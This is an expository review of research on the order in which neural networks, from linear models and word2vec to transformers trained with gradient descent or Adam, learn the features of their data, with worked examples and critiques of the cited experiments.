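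Holding many of the weights at zero is harmless only when $w$ is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, because the gradients for those weights then vanish. If some training sequences share a fixed $w$, the gradients no longer vanish, and the network also learns to answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in the merged model, where the loss on fixed tasks right after the first drop was lower when those tasks made up a larger share of training. The solution for pure in-context learning can't be used to predict which of the two abilities the network would learn first.

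With the softmax restored and everything else unchanged, the merged network's loss still dropped once, and the separate network's loss still dropped several times, with slower stretches between drops. The loss is the only reported result of this test, and the formula for the plateau levels comes from the model without softmax. The test therefore confirmed that there are stages, but did not establish which component the network learned at each one.

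Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus and eventually removed them, as in linear networks. With starting weights of intermediate size, the loss curves mixed exponential and S-shaped declines. Zhang and colleagues note that such mixtures are common in practice, including in language models.

### Gradual rank increase

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn through Gradual Rank Increase*, kept the softmax and restricted the weights instead. Their theorem assumes that the weight matrices are diagonal, so coordinates don't mix and almost all of the usual weights are fixed at zero. When the starting weights are very small, gradient flow follows a saddle-to-saddle process, activating the diagonal entries in stages and raising the rank of the weight matrices step by step.

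They also trained vision transformers, which classify images, with full weight matrices and ordinary finite steps. The effective rank of the change in the weights from their starting values increased gradually, consistent with the theory's prediction that rank would grow. But rank only counts the directions in which the weights changed, so to test a predicted order, they would have had to specify those directions before training.

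A rising rank does not show that the network was learning features, either. Take a lazy linear network with two inputs of variance 4 and 1, each of which determines its own output with coefficient 1. The learned coefficients are $1 - e^{-4t}$ and $1 - e^{-t}$. The stable rank, a common measure of effective rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It rises from $(16+1)/16 \approx 1.06$ to 2, although the kernel never changes. The vision transformers may well have learned features, but the gradual increase in rank is compatible with both theories.

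### Sparse attention in a standard block

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) came much closer to ordinary practice in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They trained a complete transformer block, with softmax attention, layer normalization and a feedforward network, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The task was to predict the next token in random sequences with a vocabulary of 50 tokens.

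The next token depends on the previous twelve, which are split into three groups of four. For each group, the rule that generates the data averages the tokens, multiplies the average by that group's fixed random matrix, and adds the result to the scores of the possible next tokens. The three matrices have scales 28.9, 17 and 10, so the most recent group matters most. Solving the task requires sparse attention, in which a head attends to only a few positions.

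The three heads started with uniform attention. By step 60, all three attended mostly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The network therefore learned the groups in order of importance, which the researchers had fixed when they built the data.

In the default task, the most important tokens are also the most recent, so a preference for recent tokens could have produced the same result. Yüksel and colleagues reversed the order of importance and report that the heads again started together and then specialized. They report the same pattern with plain stochastic gradient descent, two-block transformers and fresh data at every step.

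To explain the order, they analysed gradient flow in a simplified regression model whose attention depends only on position. When all the value weights start at zero and attention starts uniform, the value weights move first. They learn a blend of the target's matrices, each weighted in proportion to its scale $m_k$. Attention to position $k$ then increases according to how well this blend matches that position's matrix, which brings in a second factor of $m_k$. The initial push towards each position therefore depends on $m_k^2$. With the scales in the experiment, the push towards the most important position is 2.9 times as strong as towards the second and 8.4 times as strong as towards the third.

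Heads that start almost alike receive almost the same gradients, so they all learn to attend to the same position, and each supplies a third of what that position contributes to the answer. By contrast, in linear attention with small starting weights, a single head grows while the others stay small. Both theories predict that the strongest part is learned first, but they differ on how much each head contributes.

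The next stage begins when small differences between the heads have grown large enough for one head's attention to start shifting away from the first position. As this head starts to learn the second matrix, it still attends partly to the first position, so it applies the second matrix in the wrong place. The remaining heads cancel this error by learning a small negative copy of that matrix, which fades as the shifting head stops attending to the first position. Yüksel and colleagues found the same temporary negative copies in a stripped-down transformer trained on the original task, which is a more specific match than a staircase in the loss.

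The theorems don't derive the whole order from a random start. For the second stage, the main theorem assumes that the departing head already favours the second position at least as much as any later one. It proves that the head will then move to that position, but not that the head will acquire this preference. The experiment confirmed the order and some details of the mechanism, but Yüksel and colleagues did not compare the predicted times with those of the transformer, since the two models use different losses and units of time.

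They also compared the network's predictions during training with predictors that use only the first group, the first two groups, or all three. The network came closest to these predictors in that order. This comparison would be weak evidence on its own, and the attention patterns are stronger evidence for the order, because a network that learned all three groups at the same rate would also come closest to the predictors in the same order. In squared error, such a network would be nearest to the one-group predictor when it was 68 per cent trained, and nearest to the two-group predictor at 92 per cent. However, its distance from the one-group predictor would never fall below about a third of the initial value, while a network that learned the groups separately could come much closer.

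The order became less distinct as the groups became more alike. When each matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, a simplified version of the transformer still learned in three clear stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped. With equal matrices, the network first learned one group, chosen by chance, and then the other two together.

With less training data, the network completed fewer stages. Given only 600 sequences, it attended mainly to the first two groups, even as it overfitted. So a correct prediction of the order can include parts that the network never learns.

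### From a 4-gram rule to an induction head

The groups in this task all require the same kind of operation, but *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang et al., 2025) studies a target that combines two different kinds. One is a 4-gram rule, which predicts the next token from the last three. The other is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After "A B C A", for example, it predicts B.

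Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified two-layer transformer under gradient flow. The network learns the 4-gram part first, then switches abruptly to the induction head. They give two reasons for the delay. The induction head relies on weights that multiply one another, so it grows slowly while those weights are small. The proportions of the two parts in the target also affect how fast the network learns each.

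Here a task is simpler if fewer small weights have to grow together to learn it, much as in the leap theory. The analysis predicts an order and a separation in time for this mixture of tasks. A different mixture could change the relative speeds, so the analysis does not establish that every transformer learns short-range rules before copying.

Wang and colleagues call the 4-gram rule "lazy" because it ignores distant tokens, and the induction head "rich" because it uses them. Here the names describe mechanisms, not training regimes. A network can learn a 4-gram rule by changing its features a great deal, so a switch from the 4-gram rule to the induction head is not evidence that the network has left the lazy regime.

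### Which regime is a transformer in?

Sparse attention is hard to reconcile with lazy training. Suppose a head attends equally to 20 positions, and training raises the score of one of them until it receives 99 per cent of the attention. That requires the score to rise by $\ln(99\times 19) \approx 7.5$. The lazy approximation replaces the softmax with its tangent at the starting point, which gives an attention weight of only 41 per cent for the same rise, so it is far from accurate for a head this selective.

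The learning order in Yüksel and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. In their regression model, inputs vary equally at every position. If the network had many heads with random starting weights and trained lazily, all differences between positions would have the same kernel eigenvalue, so the network would learn the important and unimportant positions at the same relative rate. It can learn the important positions faster only if its attention changes in response to the target.

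These arguments apply to networks whose attention visibly changes, not to transformers in general. Whether a transformer is lazy or learns features also depends on its starting weights, output scale and learning rate. One network can even pass through both regimes, which is how a well-known explanation accounts for grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly rises. Researchers first observed this in small transformers that learned arithmetic from incomplete tables.

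### Grokking as a change of regime

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network first fits the training examples with its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, this solution fails on other data. The features continue to change slowly, and the test error falls once they suit the task. The explanation requires a network that starts out lazy, an initial kernel poorly matched to the target, and an intermediate amount of data. With too little data the network never generalizes, and with plenty of data the test error falls together with the training error.

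Their main example was a two-layer network learning a polynomial by plain gradient descent. The network showed a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, even without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Many earlier explanations had attributed this delay, known as grokking, to weight decay. The theory also predicts that a larger output multiplier $\alpha$ lengthens the delay, since it makes training lazier. Kumar and colleagues found this effect in the two-layer network and reported supporting evidence from one-layer transformers. They did not test the order in which the network learns separate features.

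Changing the output multiplier also changes the effects of the learning rate and weight decay, so it is a less clean control than it looks. Write the network as $f = \alpha\, g$, where $g$ depends on the weights. For a given error, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights in proportion to $\eta\alpha$ and the output in proportion to $\eta\alpha^2$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 therefore makes the output move 100 times as far in each step. Dividing the learning rate by 100 compensates for this, but in the usual implementations it also makes weight decay 100 times weaker per step.

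With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone halves the weights in about 700 steps. After the learning rate is divided by 100, halving them takes about 70,000 steps. If weight decay eventually made the network generalize, the delay would grow a hundredfold, which would look like support for the change-of-regime explanation. Adam needs a different correction because it rescales each gradient. The size of its steps hardly depends on $\alpha$, so the output moves in proportion to $\eta\alpha$.

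This objection applies to any transformer experiment that uses weight decay and varies only the output multiplier, but not to the polynomial experiment, which had no weight decay. A better test would choose the learning rate separately for each value of $\alpha$ and either remove weight decay or keep its total effect fixed.

A sudden rise in test accuracy is also poor evidence of a sudden change in features. Suppose the correct answer's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature develops. The highest-scoring wrong answer's score varies between test examples, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Accuracy is then 2 per cent when the correct answer's score is 0.5, 50 per cent at 0.6 and 98 per cent at 0.7. Nearly all the improvement happens during a fifth of the feature's growth, even though the feature grows at a constant rate.

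Researchers can test for a change of regime by measuring the NTK throughout training. If a change of regime explains the delay, the kernel must stay nearly fixed while the network fits the training examples, then change substantially before or during the rise in test accuracy. If the kernel changes at a steady pace from the first steps, there is no separate lazy phase, although slow feature learning could still cause the delay.

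## Do language models trained on real text follow a predicted order?

Unlike a synthetic task, ordinary text has no predefined parts, so researchers have to identify them from the text's statistics before they can predict the order in which a model learns them. The strongest quantitative result concerns word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives each word a list of a few hundred numbers, called its embedding. Words with related uses get similar embeddings.

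### Word2vec, one mode at a time

Word2vec trains on pairs of words. A training step raises the dot product of two words' embeddings, $w_i\cdot w_j$, when words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other in the text, and lowers it when the algorithm has drawn the two words at random. The output is a product of two sets of weights, so word2vec is a two-layer linear network, but the exact solutions require a squared-error loss and word2vec uses a different one. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced the loss with its Taylor approximation for small embeddings and solved the training of that version.

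Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of nearby pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_iP_j$ the share one would expect if words occurred independently. With $m = w_i\cdot w_j$, the pair contributes

$$P_{ij}\left(\tfrac{m^2}{4} - m\right) + P_iP_j\left(\tfrac{m^2}{4} + m\right)$$

to the approximate loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of the dot product,

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)} .$$

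This matrix $M^\star$ is what the embeddings factorize. Each entry measures how far a pair departs from chance:

| How often the pair occurs | Entry of $M^\star$ | Logarithm of the ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| A third as often as chance | −1 | −1.10 |
| As often as chance | 0 | 0 |
| Three times as often | 1 | 1.10 |
| Nine times as often | 1.6 | 2.20 |

The logarithm in the last column is the target of word2vec's exact loss, and earlier researchers factorized the matrix of these logarithms directly. A small model can't reproduce the whole matrix, and a least-squares fit uses too much of the model's capacity to fit pairs that almost never occur. Embeddings made this way completed 8.4 per cent of a standard set of word analogies (man is to woman as king is to queen), compared with 68.0 per cent for word2vec. Embeddings made from $M^\star$, whose entries stay between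 −2 and 2, completed 66.3 per cent.

The modes become independent only under one more assumption. A pair's weight in the loss is $P_{ij} + P_iP_j$, so pairs of common words dominate. Karkada and colleagues divided this weight out, which word2vec's own practical tricks, such as skipping many occurrences of frequent words, do approximately. The loss is then proportional to the squared distance between $M^\star$ and the matrix of dot products. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $M^\star$ and $u$ is how much of that mode the embeddings have learned, gradient flow from small weights gives

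$$\frac{du}{dt} = u\,(\lambda - u) .$$

Apart from the unit of time, this is the equation for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, so modes with large eigenvalues are learned first.

An eigenvalue is large when many words share a pattern. Suppose 500 words about one topic occur near one another three times as often as expected by chance. They form a block of ones in $M^\star$ with eigenvalue 500. A separate group of 50 words with equally strong associations has eigenvalue 50. From a starting value of 0.001, the smaller group takes about eight times as long to learn. A pattern is "simple" in this sense if many words share it, regardless of how rare each word is.

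A lazy version, which would start from a large matrix of dot products close to a multiple of the identity, would learn all the modes at the same rate, just as a lazy linear network does with whitened inputs. (This would take at least as many numbers per embedding as there are words.)

### How well the theory matched

The main experiments used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 200 numbers. Karkada and colleagues measured the growth of each mode in the approximate model and found that it matched the prediction, even in its constant factors, although training used random batches, finite steps and starting weights that were not especially small.

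For word2vec itself, the match was good but qualitative. Its modes mixed slightly during training, and some had a different rank. For example, the component for war and naval combat was eleventh in word2vec and tenth in the approximate model. In both, the first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography, and by the hundredth component there was no interpretable topic.

This prediction can be made before training, because computing and factorizing $M^\star$ uses nothing from the training run. The calculation takes about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. However, the proof for random starting weights is incomplete, because Karkada and colleagues discard terms that become small and leave a rigorous bound on those terms to future work.

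They also tested the two approximations separately, on a smaller collection of news and other English text. The Taylor approximation hardly changed how the modes grew, and the reweighting produced the clean separation between them. With arbitrary weights on the pairs, no one knows which modes the embeddings learn or how training proceeds. Reweighting can also remove an order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, one weighting of the squared loss makes all the modes grow simultaneously. Predicting the order from word counts therefore requires taking into account how the loss weights them.

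A mode also doesn't always correspond to a concept a person would name. The difference between a verb's past tense and its "-ing" form is spread over a few strong modes, with noise from many others. As the embeddings gain modes, this difference first becomes clearer, then noisier. The theory therefore predicts when the model learns each mode, but not a single time at which it learns tense.

### What a transformer adds

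Word2vec counts which words occur near each other but ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. It also gives each word one embedding for all contexts. A transformer that predicts the next token needs the joint statistics of whole sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000, a table of pairs has $10^8$ entries, and a table of 32-token sequences has $10^{128}$, almost all of them zero. Karkada and colleagues conjecture that a theory of language models will have to describe how networks learn such sparse tables, and no theory does yet. Transformers also differ from the theory's setting because they use nonlinear attention and are trained with Adam.

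Changing the task from predicting co-occurrence to predicting the next word may be enough to alter the learning order. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) compared the internal features of recurrent language models, which predate transformers, during training with those of networks trained to recognize parts of speech or topics. The language models learned parts of speech before topics, whereas word2vec's leading modes are topics. A plausible reason is that the next word depends heavily on grammar, while co-occurrence within a window of 32 words mostly reflects subject matter. The architectures and measurements also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

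### Simple statistics first

For transformers, researchers have tested the coarser prediction that networks learn to use simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured a statistic's simplicity by how many input values it combines. The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic, and the correlation between two pixels is second-order. In text, the frequency of a single token (a unigram) is first-order, and the frequency of a pair of neighbouring tokens (a bigram) is second-order.

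They reasoned that a network that uses only low-order statistics should pass two tests. If someone edits pictures of birds so that their low-order statistics match those of trucks, the network should classify them as trucks. If someone instead removes all the higher-order structure from pictures, the network should do just as well as before.

For the first test, they moved each image as little as possible while matching the means and correlations of another class. With a single pixel, the edit would be

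$$x \;\mapsto\; \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(x - \mu_A),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that pixel in the old class $A$ and the new class $B$. The full version does the same for all pixels and their correlations at once. For the second test, they sampled artificial images that had the right low-order statistics for a class but were otherwise as random as possible.

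The image networks trained for about 65,000 steps on ordinary photographs in ten classes. After about 1,000 steps, one architecture assigned over 40 per cent of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance, although to a person the images still resembled the old class. Accuracy peaked earlier on artificial images that matched only first-order statistics than on those that also matched second-order ones. Later in training, the networks relied less on both, and their accuracy often fell below chance.

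For language, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of transformers from 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They generated sequences from the unigram and bigram frequencies of Pythia's training text and measured each checkpoint's loss on them. A toy language shows how to read the results. It has two letters, equally common, and each letter repeats the one before it 90 per cent of the time. The loss, in bits per letter, is:

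| What the model uses | Loss on unigram sequences | Loss on bigram sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Letter frequencies only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The previous letter | 1.74 | 0.47 |

When a model starts to use the previous letter, its loss on unigram sequences rises, because the previous letter is misleading there. The model therefore relies most on single-letter frequencies when this loss reaches a minimum.

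Pythia's unigram loss consistently reached this minimum before its bigram loss did. Both minima came between steps 64 and 256. The losses then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, and this second fall did not happen in the image networks. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which the model infers the kind of sequence from its earlier part. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss began to decrease from earlier to later positions in the sequence at about the time the second fall started. This evidence is correlational, and smaller models tended to get worse again late in training.

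The curves hardly changed across runs of the smaller models with different random seeds. The order in which the models learn unigrams and bigrams therefore seems to come from the data and the training method, not from the starting weights.

The kernel theory and the leap theory both predict that functions of fewer inputs are learned first, so this result doesn't show which theory is right. Belrose and colleagues write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data, and observe that high-order terms should be tiny early in training. They offer this argument as motivation, and it doesn't predict when or in what order a model learns particular bigrams.

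### Interactions among several tokens

N-grams cover only neighbouring tokens, but Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions between tokens anywhere in a sequence. An interaction of order three is a joint effect of three tokens that can't be built up from effects of pairs.

They created "clones" of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, that kept interactions only up to a chosen order. Each clone is text sampled from a trained attention network whose attention weights don't depend on the input and which squares its values between layers. With $n$ layers, such a network can represent interactions up to order $2^{n-1}+1$, which is 2, 3 and 5 for one, two and three layers.

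Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks to fill in missing words in the real articles, and measured its loss on the clones. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the loss was similar on all the clones. After about 60 passes, it stopped falling on the low-order clones but kept falling on the high-order ones. They report the same sequence on a collection of simple children's stories and in models that predict the next token.

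High-order clones also contain low-order interactions, so their early improvement doesn't show when the network began to learn the high-order ones. The curves average five runs that started from the same weights, so they also don't show whether different initial weights would change the result.

The mechanism is clearer in the special networks. In a two-layer version with shortcuts around the first layer, the prediction has the form $A_2x + A_2(A_1x)^2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the layers' weights. When all weights are near zero, the first term gives $A_2$ a gradient that doesn't depend on the other weights, but the gradient for $A_1$ is proportional to a product of small weights. The last layer therefore learns pair interactions while the first layer barely changes. Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version on synthetic data with fourth-order interactions. Its loss plateaued at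 the level of the best second-order model and again at that of the best third-order model. Small-weight theories predict this pattern, though here the order comes from the architecture as well as the data.

### The first steps of attention

For a short time at the start of training, theorists can calculate a transformer's weights from the text it is trained on. Im, Oh and colleagues did this in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (ICLR 2026) for transformers with several attention layers, softmax and position information, trained on any natural text with the standard loss. But the networks have no feedforward layers, each token has its own input coordinate, the weights start at or near zero, and training uses plain gradient descent on the full dataset.

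Write $\tau$ for the learning rate times the number of steps. To leading order, the weights are:

| Weights | Size after time $\tau$ | Statistic of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $\tau$ | Which token follows which (bigrams) |
| Value | $\tau^2/2$ | Bigrams combined with which tokens occur earlier in the context |
| Attention | about $\tau^4/8$ | Which tokens help to predict what follows another |

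The powers of $\tau$ follow from how the weights multiply one another. The gradient for the output weights is constant at the start, so these weights grow like $\tau$. The gradient for the value weights is proportional to the output weights, so the value weights grow like $\tau^2/2$. The gradient for the attention weights is proportional to the product of the two, $\tau\cdot\tau^2/2$, so the attention weights grow like $\tau^4/8$. Bigrams should therefore affect predictions first and selective attention last, which agrees with the n-gram results in Pythia. All layers follow the same formulas at first and differ only later.

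The guarantee holds only very early in training, while $\tau$ is at most the smaller of $5/(8\sqrt T)$ and $1/(12L)$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $L$ the number of layers. For three layers and sequences of 2,048 tokens, the limit is about 0.014. The theorem also assumes a learning rate of at least $1/T$, so it covers no more than 28 steps in this example. By then the output weights have changed the scores of possible next tokens by at most about 0.014, and the predictions are still almost uniform. The theorem describes the direction in which the weights first move, before the network has learned any noticeable part of the task.

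Im and colleagues report that in experiments on natural text, the learned weights closely match the formulas, even beyond the early stage. They also report that the predicted features correlate with the behaviour of a practical language model. If the match lasts long enough, the formulas could help predict which associations a transformer learns early. The formulas don't predict the order in which it learns anything that depends on its layers having become different from one another.

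### The order in which skills appear

Studies of large models usually start from skills, such as translation or arithmetic, instead of modes or statistics. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested published checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They recorded when each model first exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on each task, then compared the resulting orders.

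The models first learned to copy text and to work out simple references, such as who "she" is. They then learned to change letters to capitals, to form plurals and other word forms, to translate, and finally to do harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. Over 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the ranks behave like correlated normal variables, two models with this correlation would learn a given pair of tasks in the same order about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

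| Models compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.93 |
| Two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained mostly on natural language and one on much more code | 0.87 |
| Pythia with 410 million and 12 billion parameters | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2 with 1 and 13 billion parameters | 0.72 |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters and OLMo-2 with 13 billion | 0.64 |

So the order changed little with the data mixture in that comparison, and more with model size and family. There is less evidence on random seeds. Liu and colleagues compared different models, not repeated runs of one model, but they cite a 2025 study of 50 additional Pythia runs that found consistent learning phases across seeds and sizes. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes the literature on seeds, model families and data mixtures as broadly consistent, but doesn't give a figure for the agreement.

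The high correlations depend on how one defines when a model has learned a task. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached 80 per cent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it fell to 0.08. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its low best score without being able to do the task.

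A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, since it partly measures how hard a task is. Suppose a model approaches its final accuracy exponentially, at the same relative rate, on two tasks, and ends at 100 per cent on one and 82 per cent on the other. It crosses 80 per cent at time 1.6 on the first task and 3.7 on the second.

Tasks that neither of two models learns also raise the agreement between them, because those tasks tie for last place in both orders. If two models fail the same 14 of 91 tasks and learn the rest in unrelated random orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.39. With 30 shared failures, it is about 0.69. In this experiment, the models usually stayed at zero on composite tasks that involve spelling a word backwards, so some of the 0.81 probably reflects shared failures. Computing the correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would remove this effect.

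Liu and colleagues also tested a more specific prediction, that a model learns the components of a task before the task itself. For example, it should learn to write "running" for "run", and to write in capitals, before it can write "RUNNING" for "run". This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. Since the prediction failed in more than a quarter of cases, it can serve as a rough guide but doesn't describe what the network must learn first.

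### A stable order and a derived one

A stable learning order is useful even without a theory to explain it. A developer could train a 1-billion-parameter model, list the skills in the order it learned them, and expect a larger model to learn them in roughly the same order. This empirical forecast would work just as well if every theory based on linear networks or kernels were wrong. High agreement between models doesn't support any of these theories in particular, because any theory in which the data determines the order predicts some agreement.

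Liu and colleagues used another empirical method, which represents each task as a vector of the model's internal activity on that task and predicts a combined task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. But the method needs the other tasks' curves from the same run, and examples of the combined task that the model already solves, so it can estimate a missing curve only after the run has happened.

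With a derived forecast, someone can change the text and get a new order before anyone trains a model on it. So far this has worked in detail only at small scale:

| What researchers tested | Where the order came from | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec modes | Derived from word counts | 2 million weights in the main experiments, 3 million in the checks of the approximations |
| Early transformer weights | Derived from word counts | An attention-only transformer, with a looser comparison to a practical language model |
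| Interactions of increasing order | A general expectation, derived only for simplified networks | A transformer with four attention blocks for the main result |
| Unigrams before bigrams | A general argument without times | 12 billion parameters |
| Order of skills | Observed in other models | 13 billion parameters |

To be useful for a large model, a forecast derived from theory should predict the order of learning better than the order observed in a small model does, or at least cover skills the small model never learns. For word2vec, Karkada and colleagues' theory shows exactly where the small model's order ends. Embeddings with 50 dimensions learn the 50 strongest modes, in order, and give no information about the 51st, but the matrix $M^\star$ ranks that mode too. No one has an equivalent of $M^\star$ for transformers, so the order of the skills that small models never learn is still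 the hardest to forecast.

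## Does Adam change the order?

The rate laws in the earlier sections all assume gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam mostly removes that proportionality. In the small-weight theories, a strong mode is learned first only because its weights receive larger gradients, so Adam could change the order completely.

### From Adam to sign descent

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, the averages are

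$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

and the weight changes by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average covers roughly the last 10 gradients and the second roughly the last 1,000.

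If the gradient stays at $g$, then $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$, so the weight moves by $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient of 0.001 moves it as far as a gradient of 10. Sign descent is an idealized version of Adam that takes such a step every time. Milligan (2025), in *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, notes that Adam becomes sign descent when $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ are all zero.

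### The two-input example again

Take the earlier two-layer linear network, with one path per input, variances of 4 and 1 and coefficients of 0.2 and 2. The following calculation is only an illustration, with no noise and very small steps. Under sign descent, both weights on a path grow at the same rate $r$, whatever the size of their gradients. If the product of the two weights starts at $u_0$, then

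$$u(t) = \left(\sqrt{u_0} + rt\right)^2, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\sqrt{c/2}-\sqrt{u_0}}{r},$$

until $u$ reaches the correct coefficient $c$. The variance of the input has dropped out. With $u_0 = 0.001$, the half-learning times are about $0.28/r$ and $0.97/r$, so input 1 finishes first, the reverse of gradient flow from small weights.

The plateau also disappears. Making $u_0$ a thousand times smaller changes the half-learning times only to 0.32 and 1.00, whereas under gradient flow it delayed them considerably. Both coefficients grow at the same absolute speed, so the one with the smaller final value reaches half of it sooner.

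| Variances | Coefficients | Lazy, gradient flow | Small weights, gradient flow | Small weights, sign descent (units of $1/r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.2 and 2 | 0.17 and 0.69 | 3.31 and 1.90 | 0.28 and 0.97 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.17 and 0.69 | 0.86 and 3.45 | 0.68 and 0.68 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 2 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 13.2 and 1.90 | 0.28 and 0.97 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.17 and 0.69 | 0.48 and 3.45 | 0.97 and 0.68 |

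The last row would be a good case to test experimentally, because both gradient-flow theories predict that input 1 is learned first, while under sign descent input 2 is learned first. A lazy network trained by sign descent would give the same order as the last column, because each coefficient would grow at one constant speed. In this example, the lazy and small-weight theories therefore no longer conflict when updates don't depend on gradient size.

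### Where the idealization breaks

The calculation relies on each input having its own weights. Suppose instead that the network has a single output, with target $0.2x_1 + 2x_2$. The first gradients of one neuron's two input weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 2, the covariances of the inputs with the target. Sign descent moves both weights equally. If the network instead receives the sum and the difference of the two inputs, each divided by $\sqrt2$, the gradients become proportional to $2.8/\sqrt2$ and $-1.2/\sqrt2$, which have opposite signs. In terms of the original inputs, the sign descent step then changes only the neuron's weight on input 2, which has the larger covariance. Gradient descent would behave the same way in both cases.

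When a task's modes are spread at random over many shared weights, the sign descent step's component along each mode is, on average, proportional to the gradient's component, as in gradient descent. About 36 per cent of the step's squared length lies in directions unrelated to the gradient. So sign descent can preserve the order of learning in one basis, meaning one choice of coordinates for the weights, even if it removes that order in another.

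Noise has a similar effect. If a weight's gradient has mean $\mu$ and fluctuates with standard deviation $\sigma$ from batch to batch, Adam's average step is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

For means of 0.8 and 2 with no noise, both steps equal $\eta$. With a noise level of 20, the steps are $0.04\eta$ and $0.10\eta$, nearly the same ratio as the means. Adam therefore behaves most like sign descent when batches are large, because large batches reduce the noise.

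The second average also decays slowly. Suppose a weight's gradient is about 1 while the network learns a strong mode and then falls to 0.01, the part due to a weak mode. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the weight takes about 8,000 steps to reach half its full speed, so a strong mode can delay a weak one that shares its weights. The constant $\epsilon$ matters mainly when the starting weights are very small. In a three-layer linear network with weights of about $10^{-6}$, the first gradients are about $10^{-12}$, far below the common $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. Adam's steps are then proportional to the gradient until the weights have grown.

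Experiments support the claim that Adam's behavior depends on the coordinates of the weights. Milligan describes work in which randomly rotating these coordinates usually made Adam train more slowly, while rotating each gradient matrix to its own singular directions made it train faster. A network's ordinary coordinates are thus better for Adam than random ones, but not the best available. A prediction for Adam has to account for the coordinates, and none of the gradient-flow theories do.

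### A straight boundary and a bent one

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved that gradient flow and sign descent can learn different functions from the same data. Their task has two classes in the plane. One class is a single cluster on the left, and the other consists of two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. In their main example the cluster centres are at $(-0.375, 0)$ and $(0.225, \pm0.3)$. When the clusters are round, the best rule assigns a point to the right-hand class if

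$$2x_1 + |x_2| > 0,$$

which gives a boundary bent at the origin. A "simple" rule here is one with a straight boundary, such as $x_1 > 0$.

The network has two layers, with ReLU neurons and fixed output weights, half of which are positive. Under gradient flow, every neuron ends up pointing left or right along the horizontal axis, so the boundary is straight. A neuron with a positive output weight is also pulled vertically, towards whichever right-hand cluster is closer to its direction, but the horizontal pull is stronger. As the neuron turns towards the axis, the vertical pulls from the upper and lower clusters come closer to cancelling.

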